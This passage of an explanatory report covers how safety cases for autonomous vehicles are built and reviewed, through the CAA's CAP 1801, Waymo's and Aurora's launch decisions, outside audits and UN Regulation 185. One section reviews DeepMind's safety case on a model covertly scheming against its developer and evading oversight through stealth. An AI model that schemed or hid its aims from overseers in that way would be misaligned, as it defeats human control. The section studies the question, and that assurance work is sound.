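- Children missed if the doubt is right: 6,000 ÷ 50 = 120 a year
- Collisions, if one missed child in 100 is in the shuttle's path: 1.2 a year
- Deaths, if one collision in 200 is fatal: 0.006 a year
- Expected deaths, allowing for the 10% chance that the doubt is right: 0.0006 a year

The company had estimated 0.001 deaths a year from all causes. Adding 0.0006 gives 0.0016, which is still below the minibus's 0.002, but the 0.0006 is an average of two possible outcomes. Either the shuttle will kill almost no more children than the company thought, or total deaths will reach 0.007 a year, more than three times the minibus's rate. Since the decision would change if the doubt proved right, the doubt fails the test of indefeasibility. The company should run the trials with child-sized dummies before the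 duty holder signs.

A reviewer cannot put a number on every doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) lists three kinds from Bloomfield and Rushby's work: doubts about the logic, doubts about the evidence, and doubts about whether logically valid steps are sound in the context of use. It adds a fourth, contextual doubt, which concerns outside conditions that the developer does not control. A reviewer can roughly estimate how likely it is that a sensor may not work in snow, but if the doubt is that the hazard log is incomplete, there is no particular accident whose likelihood they could estimate. The company can instead limit the possible harm, for instance by running the vehicle slowly with an attendant on board for the first three months.

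Some residual risks will be unacceptable and prompt a review, while others may be acceptable or unavoidable. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that people make these judgements consciously and record them in the case. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a form on which the developer records, for each defeater, the mitigation, how likely it is to work as intended, and the risk that remains. The likelihood is easy to leave out, but it matters because mitigations can fail. For example, an attendant who is supposed to watch for children will sometimes be looking the other way. If the developer can't mitigate a defeater, the system needs monitoring to flag a problem and a procedure to follow when that happens.

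Duty holders may also want a single figure for their confidence in the whole case. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study in which Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods of calculating such a figure and got implausible results from all of them by altering the inventors' own examples. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods use probability where logic is needed. They check that an argument is sound before calculating anything, and report in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that their own method avoids those counterexamples.

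One simple method is to add up the doubts about each claim. If a sound argument needs ten claims and the reviewer has a 1% doubt about each, the doubt about the conclusion is at most 10%, even if the claims depend on each other. The sum helps show that the doubt about a conclusion can be worrying even when the doubt about each claim is small, but it doesn't reveal whether the argument is missing a claim.

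### How a regulator reviews a case

A regulator has too many safety cases to examine all of each one, and the CAA wrote CAP 1801 to address that problem. It covers changes to any operational service and is not specific to autonomous systems. Suppose the shuttle company wants to replace its detection software. It plans to run the new software alongside the old, then let it drive with an attendant on board, and finally remove the attendant. The CAA calls these steps transitional stages, and the company has to show that each is safe.

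| Phase | What the assessor does | A question about the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that the case is suitable | Learns what will change and checks that the company has reviewed its own case | Does the case cover the control room as well as the vehicle? |
| 2. Determine the risks that govern the review | Decides how hard to look, and where | Has the software supplier worked on passenger vehicles before? |
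| 3. Assess the parts common to all stages | Examines the main claim and the treatment of uncertainty | What happens in a situation that nobody expected? |
| 4. Check that the change is credible | Decides whether the company can and will do what it plans | Will enough trained attendants be available? |
| 5. Assess each stage | Examines the scope, criteria, specifications and evidence, and the safety of the changeover | Can staff restore the old software if the new version fails? |
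| 6. Report the findings | Sorts the concerns and records the review | Which concerns would make the case unacceptable? |

By the end of the review, the authority must be satisfied on 13 points. These include that the case covers the whole change, that the predicted safety performance meets justified criteria, that uncertainties do not undermine the argument, and that the company can make the service safe again if the change fails.

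To keep the work manageable, the assessor decides in phase 2 how much to sample and from where. This depends on how dangerous the service is, how new the technology is, how competent the organisations are and how well they have written the case. If the plan is to examine six specifications, for example, the assessor should favour parts of the system that are likely to have poor evidence. For the lowest risks, the reading in phase 1 may be enough.

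The CAA admits that nobody yet knows how to turn these risk factors into a level of rigour, so planners have to rely on expert judgement. It also warns assessors against reviewing a familiar type of system less rigorously, because the one under review may differ from others of its type.

The assessor can stop after phase 1 for reasons such as poor preparation, significant errors, the wrong scope, missing mandatory topics, infeasible plans or inadequate safety analyses. Stopping early saves the regulator's time and discourages companies from relying on the regulator to find their errors.

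The authority judges only the case that the company has submitted. It cannot fill gaps in the argument, write a better one or carry out its own verification. If the argument needs independent tests to be strong enough, the company has to obtain them. But the authority may challenge the case with expert knowledge or information from elsewhere. For example, if the authority's own list of risks includes electric scooters and the company's does not, the authority can ask why, but it should not analyse the scooter risk for the company. If the company replies with a good analysis, the assessor records a finding that the analysis must go into the case, so that later readers can find it.

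Each remaining concern becomes either a deficiency or a comment. A deficiency is a concern that would make the case unacceptable if it remained. The CAA suggests four categories:

- D1: a potential safety issue with the change itself
- D2: a deficiency in the safety case
- D3: failure to comply with a mandatory requirement
- D4: a query or recommendation that leaves an issue to resolve

Comments are either suggestions (C1) or trivial corrections such as spelling mistakes (C2). The late braking would be a D1, because the shuttle may be dangerous. The missing trials with child-sized dummies would be a D2, because the shuttle may be safe but the company has not shown that it is. The company can use the distinction between D1 and D2 to decide whether to start with the vehicle or the evidence.

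Nobody may drop a concern because the review has run out of time. The person who collates the findings also looks for minor concerns that together suggest a larger one. For example, three small errors in one contractor's work could justify a new finding about that contractor.

If the authority finds the case acceptable, the change may proceed. If not, the company can revise and resubmit the case or abandon the change. The authority may also decide at the outset not to review a low-risk change. The company can then make the change once it has followed its approved procedures and produced a valid safety case.

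### A review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that conflict with the developer's intentions. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness, or an understanding of its own circumstances, and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm this way. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have these abilities at the required level, so DeepMind concluded that it could not cause severe harm by scheming.

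Barrett and colleagues reviewed this case with a team of six, each working about one day a week for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified what the main claim meant before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. Each member first read the case alone and wrote down any concerns. The team then modelled the system, worked out for itself the ways severe harm might arise, and assessed how rigorous the case needed to be. Two members each took one branch of the argument, listed defeaters and criticised each other's work. Others weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases.

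The published case lacked much of the information the reviewers needed. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had published it as research. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they adopted their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. It was also unclear whether "AI model" included the model's tools, memory and safeguards, and whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The case also had no hazard log, risk targets or summary of the remaining risk.

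Barrett and colleagues objected mainly to DeepMind's premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind supported it with the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues offered two counterexamples in which nobody had to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

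CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the claim about humans. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they do not show that an AI could deliberately cause such harm without stealth. But they are evidence against DeepMind's main claim as worded, that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. Barrett and colleagues understood that DeepMind had made this claim broad on purpose, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. Much of the argument depends on that assumption, and Barrett and colleagues found little evidence for it. DeepMind had cited "threat modelling and examples", but they found only a short paragraph comparing the model with human employees.

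The team judged the evidence from tests of the model to be somewhat stronger. It gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on these tasks, but only weak support to the claim that the model lacked the relevant abilities in real use. The two members who weighed this evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the tests from different angles, but the resulting ratings were not directly useful.

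DeepMind had itself listed some defeaters but said the case would still hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted the remaining risks. It had neither quantified them nor explained why they were acceptable, and in the reviewers' view nobody can accept residual risks while defeaters remain unmitigated. DeepMind had reported its doubts openly, which many developers do not do, but had not expressed them as risks that a decision maker could weigh. The reviewers did not assess confidence in the main claim, since a figure for an incomplete argument would have meant little.

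The review held the document to the standard for a deployment decision, but the document may have been a research paper, in which case some of the gaps look less serious. Barrett and colleagues praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to release the tests, and said that the shortcomings reflected the state of the field. Their strongest finding, which doesn't depend on the document's purpose, was that a reader who wanted to use the case for a decision could not have worked out which system, which users or how much harm it covered.

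It is less clear how much Assurance 2.0 contributed. One of its inventors was on the team, and nobody compared it with another method on the same case. Members had already raised many of the concerns in their first, unstructured reading, although they had studied the method the week before. The team never returned to a few early concerns, including that the case treated scheming as an ability a model either has or lacks, when it might be partial. The structured work added evidence, counterexamples and a clearer account of why the gaps mattered.

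### How independent a reviewer must be, and what it costs

Reviewers need to be free to reject a safety case. Someone who works for the developer can find plenty of faults but may hesitate to report one that would delay the launch. Independence also means forming an opinion before hearing anyone else's, so an outside expert who begins with a two-hour presentation by the developer has already lost some independence. Barrett and colleagues had members assess important topics alone before discussing them, so that they would not simply adopt each other's views. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, an approach they took from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson.

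The DeepMind reviewers worked at a distance from the company, so they spent part of their time reconstructing a system model and risk analysis that DeepMind might already have had. With closer contact, they could have rejected the case early, asked for the missing documents and spent that time on the argument. Other outside reviewers of AI companies have worked more closely with the developer.

The CAA allows its assessors to follow a project from the start. They may use what they learn to challenge the safety case, but not to fill gaps in it. This is a sensible rule for any reviewer, because an assessor who thinks "the case doesn't explain this, but I remember the engineers dealing with it" has begun to do the company's job. Where evidence is confidential, Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and give trusted reviewers controlled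 access.

Their review took about four person-months for a single round on a short public document. At an assumed £800 a day, 78 days of work would cost a little over £60,000. That is trivial for a company that develops frontier AI models, but it is more than half the £100,000 that ALARP could require the shuttle company to spend on halving its risk over ten years. The shuttle company would do better to pay a good reviewer for a few days to examine the hazard log and the two or three largest risks.

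Time may be a greater obstacle than money. DeepMind published its case in May 2025 and limited it to the model's immediate successors within four months, but the review did not appear until April 2026. A review that late can improve the next safety case, but it is too late to inform the decision whether to deploy the model. Adding assessors shortens the work only up to a point, and the CAA warns that dividing a case among several of them makes each less likely to notice inconsistencies between its parts.

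Developers who change their software every few weeks need reviews that cover only what has changed. Under the CAA's method, the company does not have to justify the unaffected parts of the system again, but it must identify every part whose existing evidence the change undermines, including parts that nobody has altered. Suppose the shuttle's new detection software is more accurate but takes 0.3 seconds longer to recognise a pedestrian. The brakes have not changed, but the delay lengthens the stopping distance as much as the late braking did, so the company has to revise its entry on children who step out between parked cars.

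## How does a developer decide that its own vehicle is ready?

The company has to decide whether the shuttle's new detection software is good enough to use before a regulator or an outside reviewer sees it. Most US states allow driverless vehicles, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. In some places no authority has to approve them first, so the developer's decision is the last check before launch. Two American companies, Waymo (driverless taxis) and Aurora (driverless trucks), have published detailed accounts of how they decide.

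### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo holds a readiness review before it releases safety-relevant software, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle (Waymo, *Safe to Deploy*, 2025). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure from inside the company. Each review covers one configuration of hardware and software, in a particular vehicle and service, at stated places and on a stated scale. The reviewers apply twelve criteria.

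| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the causes of each hazard and reduced those above a risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its written requirements, and the risk from any it fails |
| Collision avoidance testing | How well it escapes conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model driver |
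| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often it stops improperly, gets stranded or drives too slowly |
| Rules of the road | How well it obeys traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users | How it behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | How it performs in scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how fast new ones are turning up |
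| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with every escalated bug, assuming the worst plausible harm |
| Risk management | Whether each remaining risk above "very low" has approval and a fix on schedule |
| Field safety | Whether staff can spot new dangers in service and suspend operations |

Some of these criteria measure how well the vehicle drives, while others measure whether staff have finished their work. Completing every planned hazard analysis, for example, is necessary, but it doesn't show that the vehicle drives well.

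The collision prediction combines real collisions with simulated ones. When a test driver takes over from the software, Waymo simulates what would have happened otherwise, so that the prediction includes crashes the driver prevented (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*). The simulation depends on a model of how other people would have reacted to the vehicle, which Webb and colleagues acknowledge is uncertain.

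Waymo's collision avoidance test compares its vehicle with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. The test covers only conflicts that someone else starts. A vehicle that caused crashes by braking for no reason could pass it, so another criterion has to cover that fault.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to find gaps in the criteria for driving behaviour. It maps each criterion by how severe the harm could be, who started the conflict, which driving ability is tested, whether the system is working normally, and whether the criterion applies to single events or averages. Overlaying the maps shows which combinations no criterion covers.

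### From twelve findings to one decision

Suppose Waymo wants to release software that can drive in denser fog. The review would run roughly as follows:

1. Each criterion has an owner, a specialist who recommends a target for the release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the recommendations, and the Safety Board approves the targets.
2. The owners evaluate the software, write a report on each criterion and present their findings.
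3. The steering committee weighs the reports together and drafts a recommendation.
4. The Safety Board decides whether to approve the release, and under what limits.

The Safety Board is accountable for the decision. Webb and colleagues describe its members as executives from the safety, engineering and product teams.

Waymo combines the twelve findings by judgement rather than a formula because, Favarò and colleagues (2025) say, nobody can yet add up the risks from so many different sources. No criterion formally takes priority over the others, although single events have blocked deployments in the past. Favarò and colleagues (2023) wrote that missing a target would delay approval. Together, the two accounts suggest that a missed target leads to more work and discussion but doesn't automatically stop a release.

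A good argument for this flexibility is that the criteria overlap and some are more mature than others. Waymo often introduces a new criterion for information only and makes it part of the formal review later. If the fog software easily met its collision target but stopped slightly too often, a strict rule would require the board to reject it. With flexibility, the board could approve it for slow streets, where a stopped car is less dangerous.

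The same flexibility would let a board eager to launch find reasons to discount any failed criterion. Setting targets in advance helps because everyone in the review can see when one is missed. But the same board approves both the targets and the release. If it had to give a written reason for every missed target, it would find it harder to excuse the same failure twice.

The board also decides how to launch. It can exclude the denser fog from the permitted conditions, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage, or allow more of that mileage in cities Waymo knows well. Suppose Waymo predicts one serious-injury crash per 10 million miles but cannot rule out one per 2 million. A cap of 500,000 miles would limit the expected number of such crashes to 0.25, even at the worse rate.

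The cap limits the total harm but not the risk per mile, so a pedestrian who meets one of the cars in fog is in as much danger as before. Staff would also learn little from a clean record over the first 500,000 miles, because even at the worse rate the fleet would have a 78% chance of no serious-injury crash. They would need to watch for warning signs that occur more often than crashes, such as late braking.

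### How Waymo records the risks that remain

Waymo's staff compare what the vehicle should do with what it does on the road or in simulation, and rate each resulting risk by likelihood and severity. A risk that stays above "very low" after mitigation becomes an "escalated issue" with a deadline. The risk management criterion requires each issue to be reviewed, approved and progressing on schedule. It does not require every issue to be closed, so a release can apparently go ahead while engineers are still working on some.

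More serious risks get a more senior review. Webb and colleagues say that issues needing senior management's attention go to the Safety Board. Like the British military's grid, this system rates risks one at a time, so it can miss a large combined risk. The predicted collision rate is a partial check on the total risk, because it covers only the kinds of collision that have occurred in testing or simulation.

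After launch, the field safety team compares the fleet's performance with the predictions used to approve it. Engineers are on call at all hours and can restrict some or all of the fleet.

### What Waymo's safety case adds

Waymo uses a readiness review to decide whether a particular release can go ahead, and a safety case to test whether that review deserves trust. The safety case's top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. Beneath it is a claim for each criterion, supported by two others: that the criterion is reasonable, and that Waymo's method gives credible evidence that the vehicle meets it.

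Waymo writes these arguments in tables, without GSN diagrams. Alongside the argument and evidence, one column lists limitations and another lists the alternatives Waymo rejected and why. Favarò and colleagues (2023) added these columns to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only evidence that supports one's view. Certified safety experts who did not develop or run the review process write the case. The owners of the criteria check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias.

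This structure suits a company that changes its software often, because much of the argument still applies after each release. But a company can follow a sound process and still approve a bad release, so anyone judging the fog software would need the reports from that review as well as the safety case.

### Aurora closes a safety case before it launches

Aurora requires a completed safety case before its vehicles drive without a human on board. It builds each case from its published framework, a general set of claims (Aurora, 2021). The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The supporting claims are that the vehicles drive proficiently, fail safely, keep improving and withstand threats, and that the company is trustworthy.

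Aurora's staff select the claims that apply to each use. In 2022 there were about 200 claims for driving with an operator behind the wheel, almost 500 for driving without one, and about 550 for driverless trucks that customers own and run (Aurora, 2022). Each claim goes to a team, which gathers evidence for assessment. The Safety Review Board, made up of senior leaders and executives, can then approve, restrict or postpone the planned operation.

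A closed safety case can still contain known weaknesses. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains that a claim closes when the system passes the relevant test. If the system fails, staff identify the risk and resolve or reduce it, or the board accepts it. An outsider would need to know how many claims ended with the board accepting a risk to judge how demanding this condition is.

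The board also examines outstanding risks together, in what Aurora calls a Global Risk Review, so that it can notice when many small risks add up. The leaders of functions such as software and operations own the risks that arise from their work, and the chief executive is ultimately accountable for safety.

Before Aurora launched its first driverless route, between Dallas and Houston, its engineers reconstructed fatal crashes there from 2018 to 2022 that involved human-driven heavy trucks. In 29 of them, Aurora's system could have been driving the vehicle that started the conflict, and the company concluded that the system would have prevented all 29.

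The simulations are useful evidence that the system avoids some fatal human errors. Even if they were perfect and the crashes were a random sample, 29 successes out of 29 would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system prevents at least 90% of such crashes. The simulations also cannot reveal crashes that the software would cause but a human would have avoided.

Aurora closed the safety case and launched around the start of May 2025. Before the end of the month, it put a human observer in the cab as a precaution because of hardware concerns, according to OECD's *Aurora Advances Autonomous Trucking Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). No malfunction or injury had prompted the change. The change shows how soon a company may have to revisit the conditions of a launch it has just approved. Aurora has since expanded, and in July 2026 it launched a second generation of driverless trucks (FleetOwner,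 *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, 2026).

### What the two companies disclose

Waymo has published its criteria, the roles of its decision makers and many of its research methods. Favarò and colleagues (2025) leave out the numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure, but they refer readers to other papers for how Waymo sets some of those targets. Webb and colleagues kept the collision avoidance scenarios and metrics proprietary. The 2023 paper explains how Waymo builds its safety case but does not present the case.

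Aurora discloses more about what it tries to prove, because the claims in its framework are public. Its safety report lists the states and roads where it expected to operate, and at what speeds. But in its account of the launch decision, Aurora mentions an acceptable level of performance without giving a figure, and its framework includes the claims but not the evidence for them.

Companies have some reason to withhold details, since a published list of test scenarios would help competitors and a description of an unfixed security flaw could help an attacker. Neither reason applies strongly to the overall risk target. If a company doesn't publish that target, people who share the road with its vehicles can't learn how much risk was accepted on their behalf, even if they can learn who accepted it.

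### The people who decide also gain from launching

The executives on these boards run companies that need to launch. In October 2026, Aurora expected revenue in 2027 to be 150% higher than in late 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). Aurora also says it considers business and legal risks alongside the safety case in its release process.

A serious crash also hurts the company's business, and the company can lose its permit, as Cruise did in 2023. This gives executives a strong reason to be careful, but it may not be strong enough. Suppose a three-month delay would cost a company $30 million and remove a 1% chance of a crash that would cost it $1 billion. The expected cost of the crash is $10 million, so launching now is cheaper for the company. Executives may also give less weight to a rare crash that would probably happen after they had left.

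Giving someone else the power to challenge executives is better than taking them off the board, because executives control the money and staff needed to reduce the risk.

**Separate reporting lines.** Safety staff can speak more freely if their pay and promotion don't depend on the person responsible for the launch date. Waymo provides some of this independence by having different people write the safety case and own the criteria, although all of them work for Waymo. Aurora forbids retaliation against employees who report safety concerns. It also has an outside Safety Advisory Board, whose members include former heads of the US road safety regulator and an insurers' safety institute. The board advises the company at monthly meetings, but Aurora's executives decide whether to launch.

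Favarò and colleagues (2025) describe no right for Waymo's safety staff to veto a release, and Aurora describes its board's decision as collective. After launch, more people can intervene. Waymo's on-call engineers can restrict its fleet, and any Aurora employee can report an issue that might justify grounding Aurora's. A veto would give a safety chief similar power before anyone was exposed to the risk.

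A veto is weak if the chief executive can dismiss the person who uses it. A veto could also make its holder too cautious, because people would blame them for a crash but not for deaths that a delay might cause. One compromise is the rule suggested for the shuttle, under which a chief executive who overrules the safety director signs for the risk. The company could also require that its board be notified.

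An outside auditor can look for problems that employees have come to accept. The audit's usefulness depends on the question the company asks the auditor.

### What outside auditors have checked

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has carried out most of the published audits. In 2024 Aurora hired the firm to examine Aurora's safety management system, the processes it uses to find and control risk. Over two months, the auditors read documents and interviewed the chief executive, safety leaders and randomly chosen employees. They concluded that Aurora exceeded industry guidance. They did not audit the driverless safety case, which Aurora was still completing in March 2025.

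TÜV SÜD first reviewed Waymo's programme for working with emergency services (Waymo, 2024). It then audited Waymo's safety case programme and its remote assistance programme, in which staff give information to vehicles in unusual situations. For the safety case programme, the auditors reviewed the policies for writing claims and finding evidence, and interviewed staff to check that they followed these policies. For remote assistance, they also spent several days observing operations. Waymo (2025) reports that both audited programmes met the relevant industry guidance, and that the safety case programme also met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases.

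These checks were useful because a good procedure has no effect if staff ignore it. But the audit covered how Waymo manages its safety case, and the announced findings don't include a judgement that the residual risk of any release was acceptable.

The industry also helps write the guidance. Both Waymo audits in 2025 used best practices from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and Aurora says it contributed to the group's new best practice on safety cases. It makes sense to involve developers because they know the technology well, but they are unlikely to write a standard their own companies would fail.

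In June 2026 a different firm, Edge Case, announced the results of a three-month audit of Aurora's safety case itself. It found the case well structured, in line with industry best practice and actively maintained (Edge Case, 2026). The firm also said that the audit emphasised the system's "maturity and readiness for America's highways". This claim goes further than the three findings, because a company can structure and maintain a safety case well and still accept too much risk.

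The audit came more than a year after the first driverless launch, so it could not have informed the decision to launch. A past list of Aurora's Safety Advisory Board included an engineer from Edge Case Research, which appears to be the auditor under an earlier name (Aurora). The engineer is not on the 2025 list, and this earlier connection does not show that the audit was biased.

TÜV SÜD is also due to assess how the autonomous truck company Einride governs safety, including how it maintains its safety case (Sustainable Truck & Van, *TÜV SÜD to certificate Einride's autonomous safety management governance framework*).

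To audit the acceptance decision, an auditor could pick a past release without warning and ask for its original targets, the specialists' reports, the list of open risks and the minutes of the board meeting. The auditor could then see which targets the software had missed, who had objected, and whether the software's record on the road matched what the board had expected when it approved the release.

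## What do regulators require before an autonomous vehicle may operate?

A developer can ignore a critical report from an auditor it hired, but not a regulator with the power to keep its vehicles off the road. If the shuttle company wanted to extend its campus loop along a public road to the railway station, what it had to show, and to whom, would depend on the country.

In the European Union, an authority must test and approve a vehicle design before anyone may sell it, a process called type approval. American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, as the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. According to *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026), regulators mainly test a manufacturer's evidence before sale under type approval, but after sale under self-certification, when they search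 incoming reports for problems.

### The UN regulation and its date

The United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules has members of both kinds, so in June 2026 it voted for two texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement that includes the United States. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), each country in that agreement should start the process of putting some or all of the text into national law, and must explain why in writing if it finds it can't.

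Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, vans, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which lists the text as UN document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137. The drafters replaced a placeholder with the number 185 in the final version (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026), but the UN's legal notice still prints the number in square brackets.

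Under the legal notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object to the regulation. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it counts as adopted and enters into force the day that period ends, which would be about 30 January 2027. A country can still opt out or delay applying it. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives a January 2027 start and dates the vote to 24 June. UN News expected the regulation to take effect sooner, about a month after the vote.

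### Four checks before approval

Under Regulation 185, the authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system, checks that the manufacturer's test methods are credible, assesses the safety case and runs some tests of its own. The authority can designate a testing firm to do much of this work.

The audit covers the manufacturer's processes over the whole life of the system. An auditor could ask how a report of late braking gets from a test driver to an engineer who can change the software, and then follow a real report along that path. The guidance that goes with the regulation may encourage a less thorough check. In July 2026, drafters proposed replacing a reference to "effective communication channels" with one to the existence of such channels, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Under that wording, a company could pass the audit even if nobody read the reports sent through its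 channel. The drafters also proposed that the guidance on competence focus on whether training plans exist and are kept up to date.

Credibility matters most for simulation, because a manufacturer can run thousands of simulated trips overnight. If the simulator predicts that the shuttle will stop in 8 metres but it takes 9.5 metres on the track, those trips are poor evidence until somebody explains the difference. In comments to NHTSA, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US manufacturers and developers, objected to this part of the draft global regulation. It said the rules extend to the qualifications of individual simulation staff but give no benchmark for how much validation is sufficient.

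The safety case must show that the system meets the regulation's requirements and poses no unreasonable risk. One requirement in the draft global text is that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance considers this unachievable because sensors get blocked, other people behave unpredictably and vehicles need room to stop. It would prefer a test of unreasonable risk.

The effect of this requirement depends on how an authority interprets "cause". If a child steps out two metres ahead of the shuttle, the authority could say that the child's movement caused the collision, or that the shuttle's speed of 10 km/h did. Almost no safety case could meet the requirement if it were read strictly. Its one advantage over the Alliance's wording is that a manufacturer could not excuse crashes that its vehicle causes by pointing to a larger number that it prevents.

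The authority's own tests, termed "confirmatory" in the regulation, are too few to prove that a vehicle is safe. Suppose the manufacturer claims that the shuttle fails to stop in time in no more than 1 run in 1,000. If the authority makes 20 runs and all succeed, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 14%. A single failure would be much more informative, because a shuttle that met the claim would have at most a 2% chance of failing even once in 20 runs. The authority would then have good reason to doubt the claim and the testing behind it.

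### When the authority's tests contradict the manufacturer's

A proposal for the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), sets out what should follow an apparent failure:

1. The assessor gives the results to the manufacturer.
2. The manufacturer runs the same tests.
3. If its results agree with the assessor's, it develops a remedy and provides evidence to the assessor.
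4. If they differ, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next.

Repeating the tests is sensible because a badly placed dummy or a wet track can make a good vehicle fail, but it works poorly for intermittent faults. A shuttle that fails one run in 20 has a 60% chance of passing ten repeats in a row, and the manufacturer could then present the authority's result as a mistake. Unless somebody finds an error in the original test, the assessor should add all the runs together, and one failure in 30 is still far above 1 in 1,000.

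The proposal provides no way to settle a dispute that remains after the discussion. The authority can refuse approval, which gives it the stronger position. But the manufacturer has the software logs and the engineers who can interpret them, so an assessor without comparable expertise may find it hard to reject a plausible explanation.

### What the guidance leaves to the assessor

The guidance is still a draft. The working party behind it asked the UN forum to discuss it in November 2026 and consider adopting it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). So the regulation will probably take effect before the guidance does.

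Assessors have considerable freedom to choose the confirmatory tests. Under a proposed explanation on GlobalAutoRegs, the choice depends on the system's features, its operational design domain and the scenarios in the safety case. Tests can take place inside the domain, at its boundary or outside it, and some can be virtual. For example, an assessor could drive the shuttle into thick fog to see whether it stops in the middle of a junction.

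SAE, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards, wanted the guidance to define the assessor's tests as a check on the accuracy of the manufacturer's own testing (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). Assessors who only repeat the manufacturer's tests won't discover that a shuttle overlooks people in dark coats if the manufacturer never tested for that. SAE dealt with missing scenarios in a separate proposal, also titled GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Under that proposal, the assessor could name a missing scenario at an earlier stage and ask the manufacturer for test evidence, following a protocol both sides agree on.

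That would fill the gap in the evidence, but the manufacturer would know the crucial test in advance and could adjust the software to pass it. An unannounced test by the authority would be more convincing, and the authority could still share the result afterwards so that the manufacturer could challenge it.

Assessors also have to judge how the manufacturer has defined a competent and careful driver. Under draft wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers explain how they determine and apply this benchmark, and may combine several approaches, none of which is presumed to be better than the others. One company might compare its vehicle with a mathematical model of an attentive driver, and another with crash statistics for sober drivers. An assessor would have to decide whether each benchmark is demanding enough without a common figure to compare it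 with.

Some uncertainty comes from the regulation itself. In September 2026, the UK listed requirements with no matching assessment provision and assessment provisions with no matching requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UK asked whether to align, simplify or remove the section on assessment. In October, Japan proposed a review of how the rules apply to end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task. It is hard to trace how such a system reaches a decision, so an assessor who sees it fail may not learn why.

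Differences between assessors matter because countries recognise each other's approvals. When Switzerland asked about the rules on an authority's competence, the UK's representative said those rules would apply only to the authority that grants the approval. Other countries then rely on an assessment they didn't make, and a manufacturer has a reason to apply wherever assessors are least demanding. The forum has set up workshops, running until November 2028, where authorities can compare their interpretations.

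The arrangement spares manufacturers from repeating the same assessment in every country and lets authorities examine dangers that no fixed test covers. But people in every country that recognises the approval depend on the skill of one team of assessors.

### Britain's three decisions

The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme*, published on 31 March 2026, explains how a company can run vehicles without a safety driver in Britain before the Automated Vehicles Act takes full effect. The guidance already uses the UN method, basing its assessment on the March draft of the UN regulation. A passenger service needs three decisions.

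| Decision | Who makes it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle special order | Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), for the Secretary of State | Exempts the vehicle from rules it can't meet and sets conditions on its use |
| Listing under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 | Secretary of State for Transport | Recognises that the vehicle can drive itself safely and lawfully in at least some circumstances |
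| Automated passenger services permit | Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), for the Secretary of State | Replaces the usual taxi, minicab or bus licensing |

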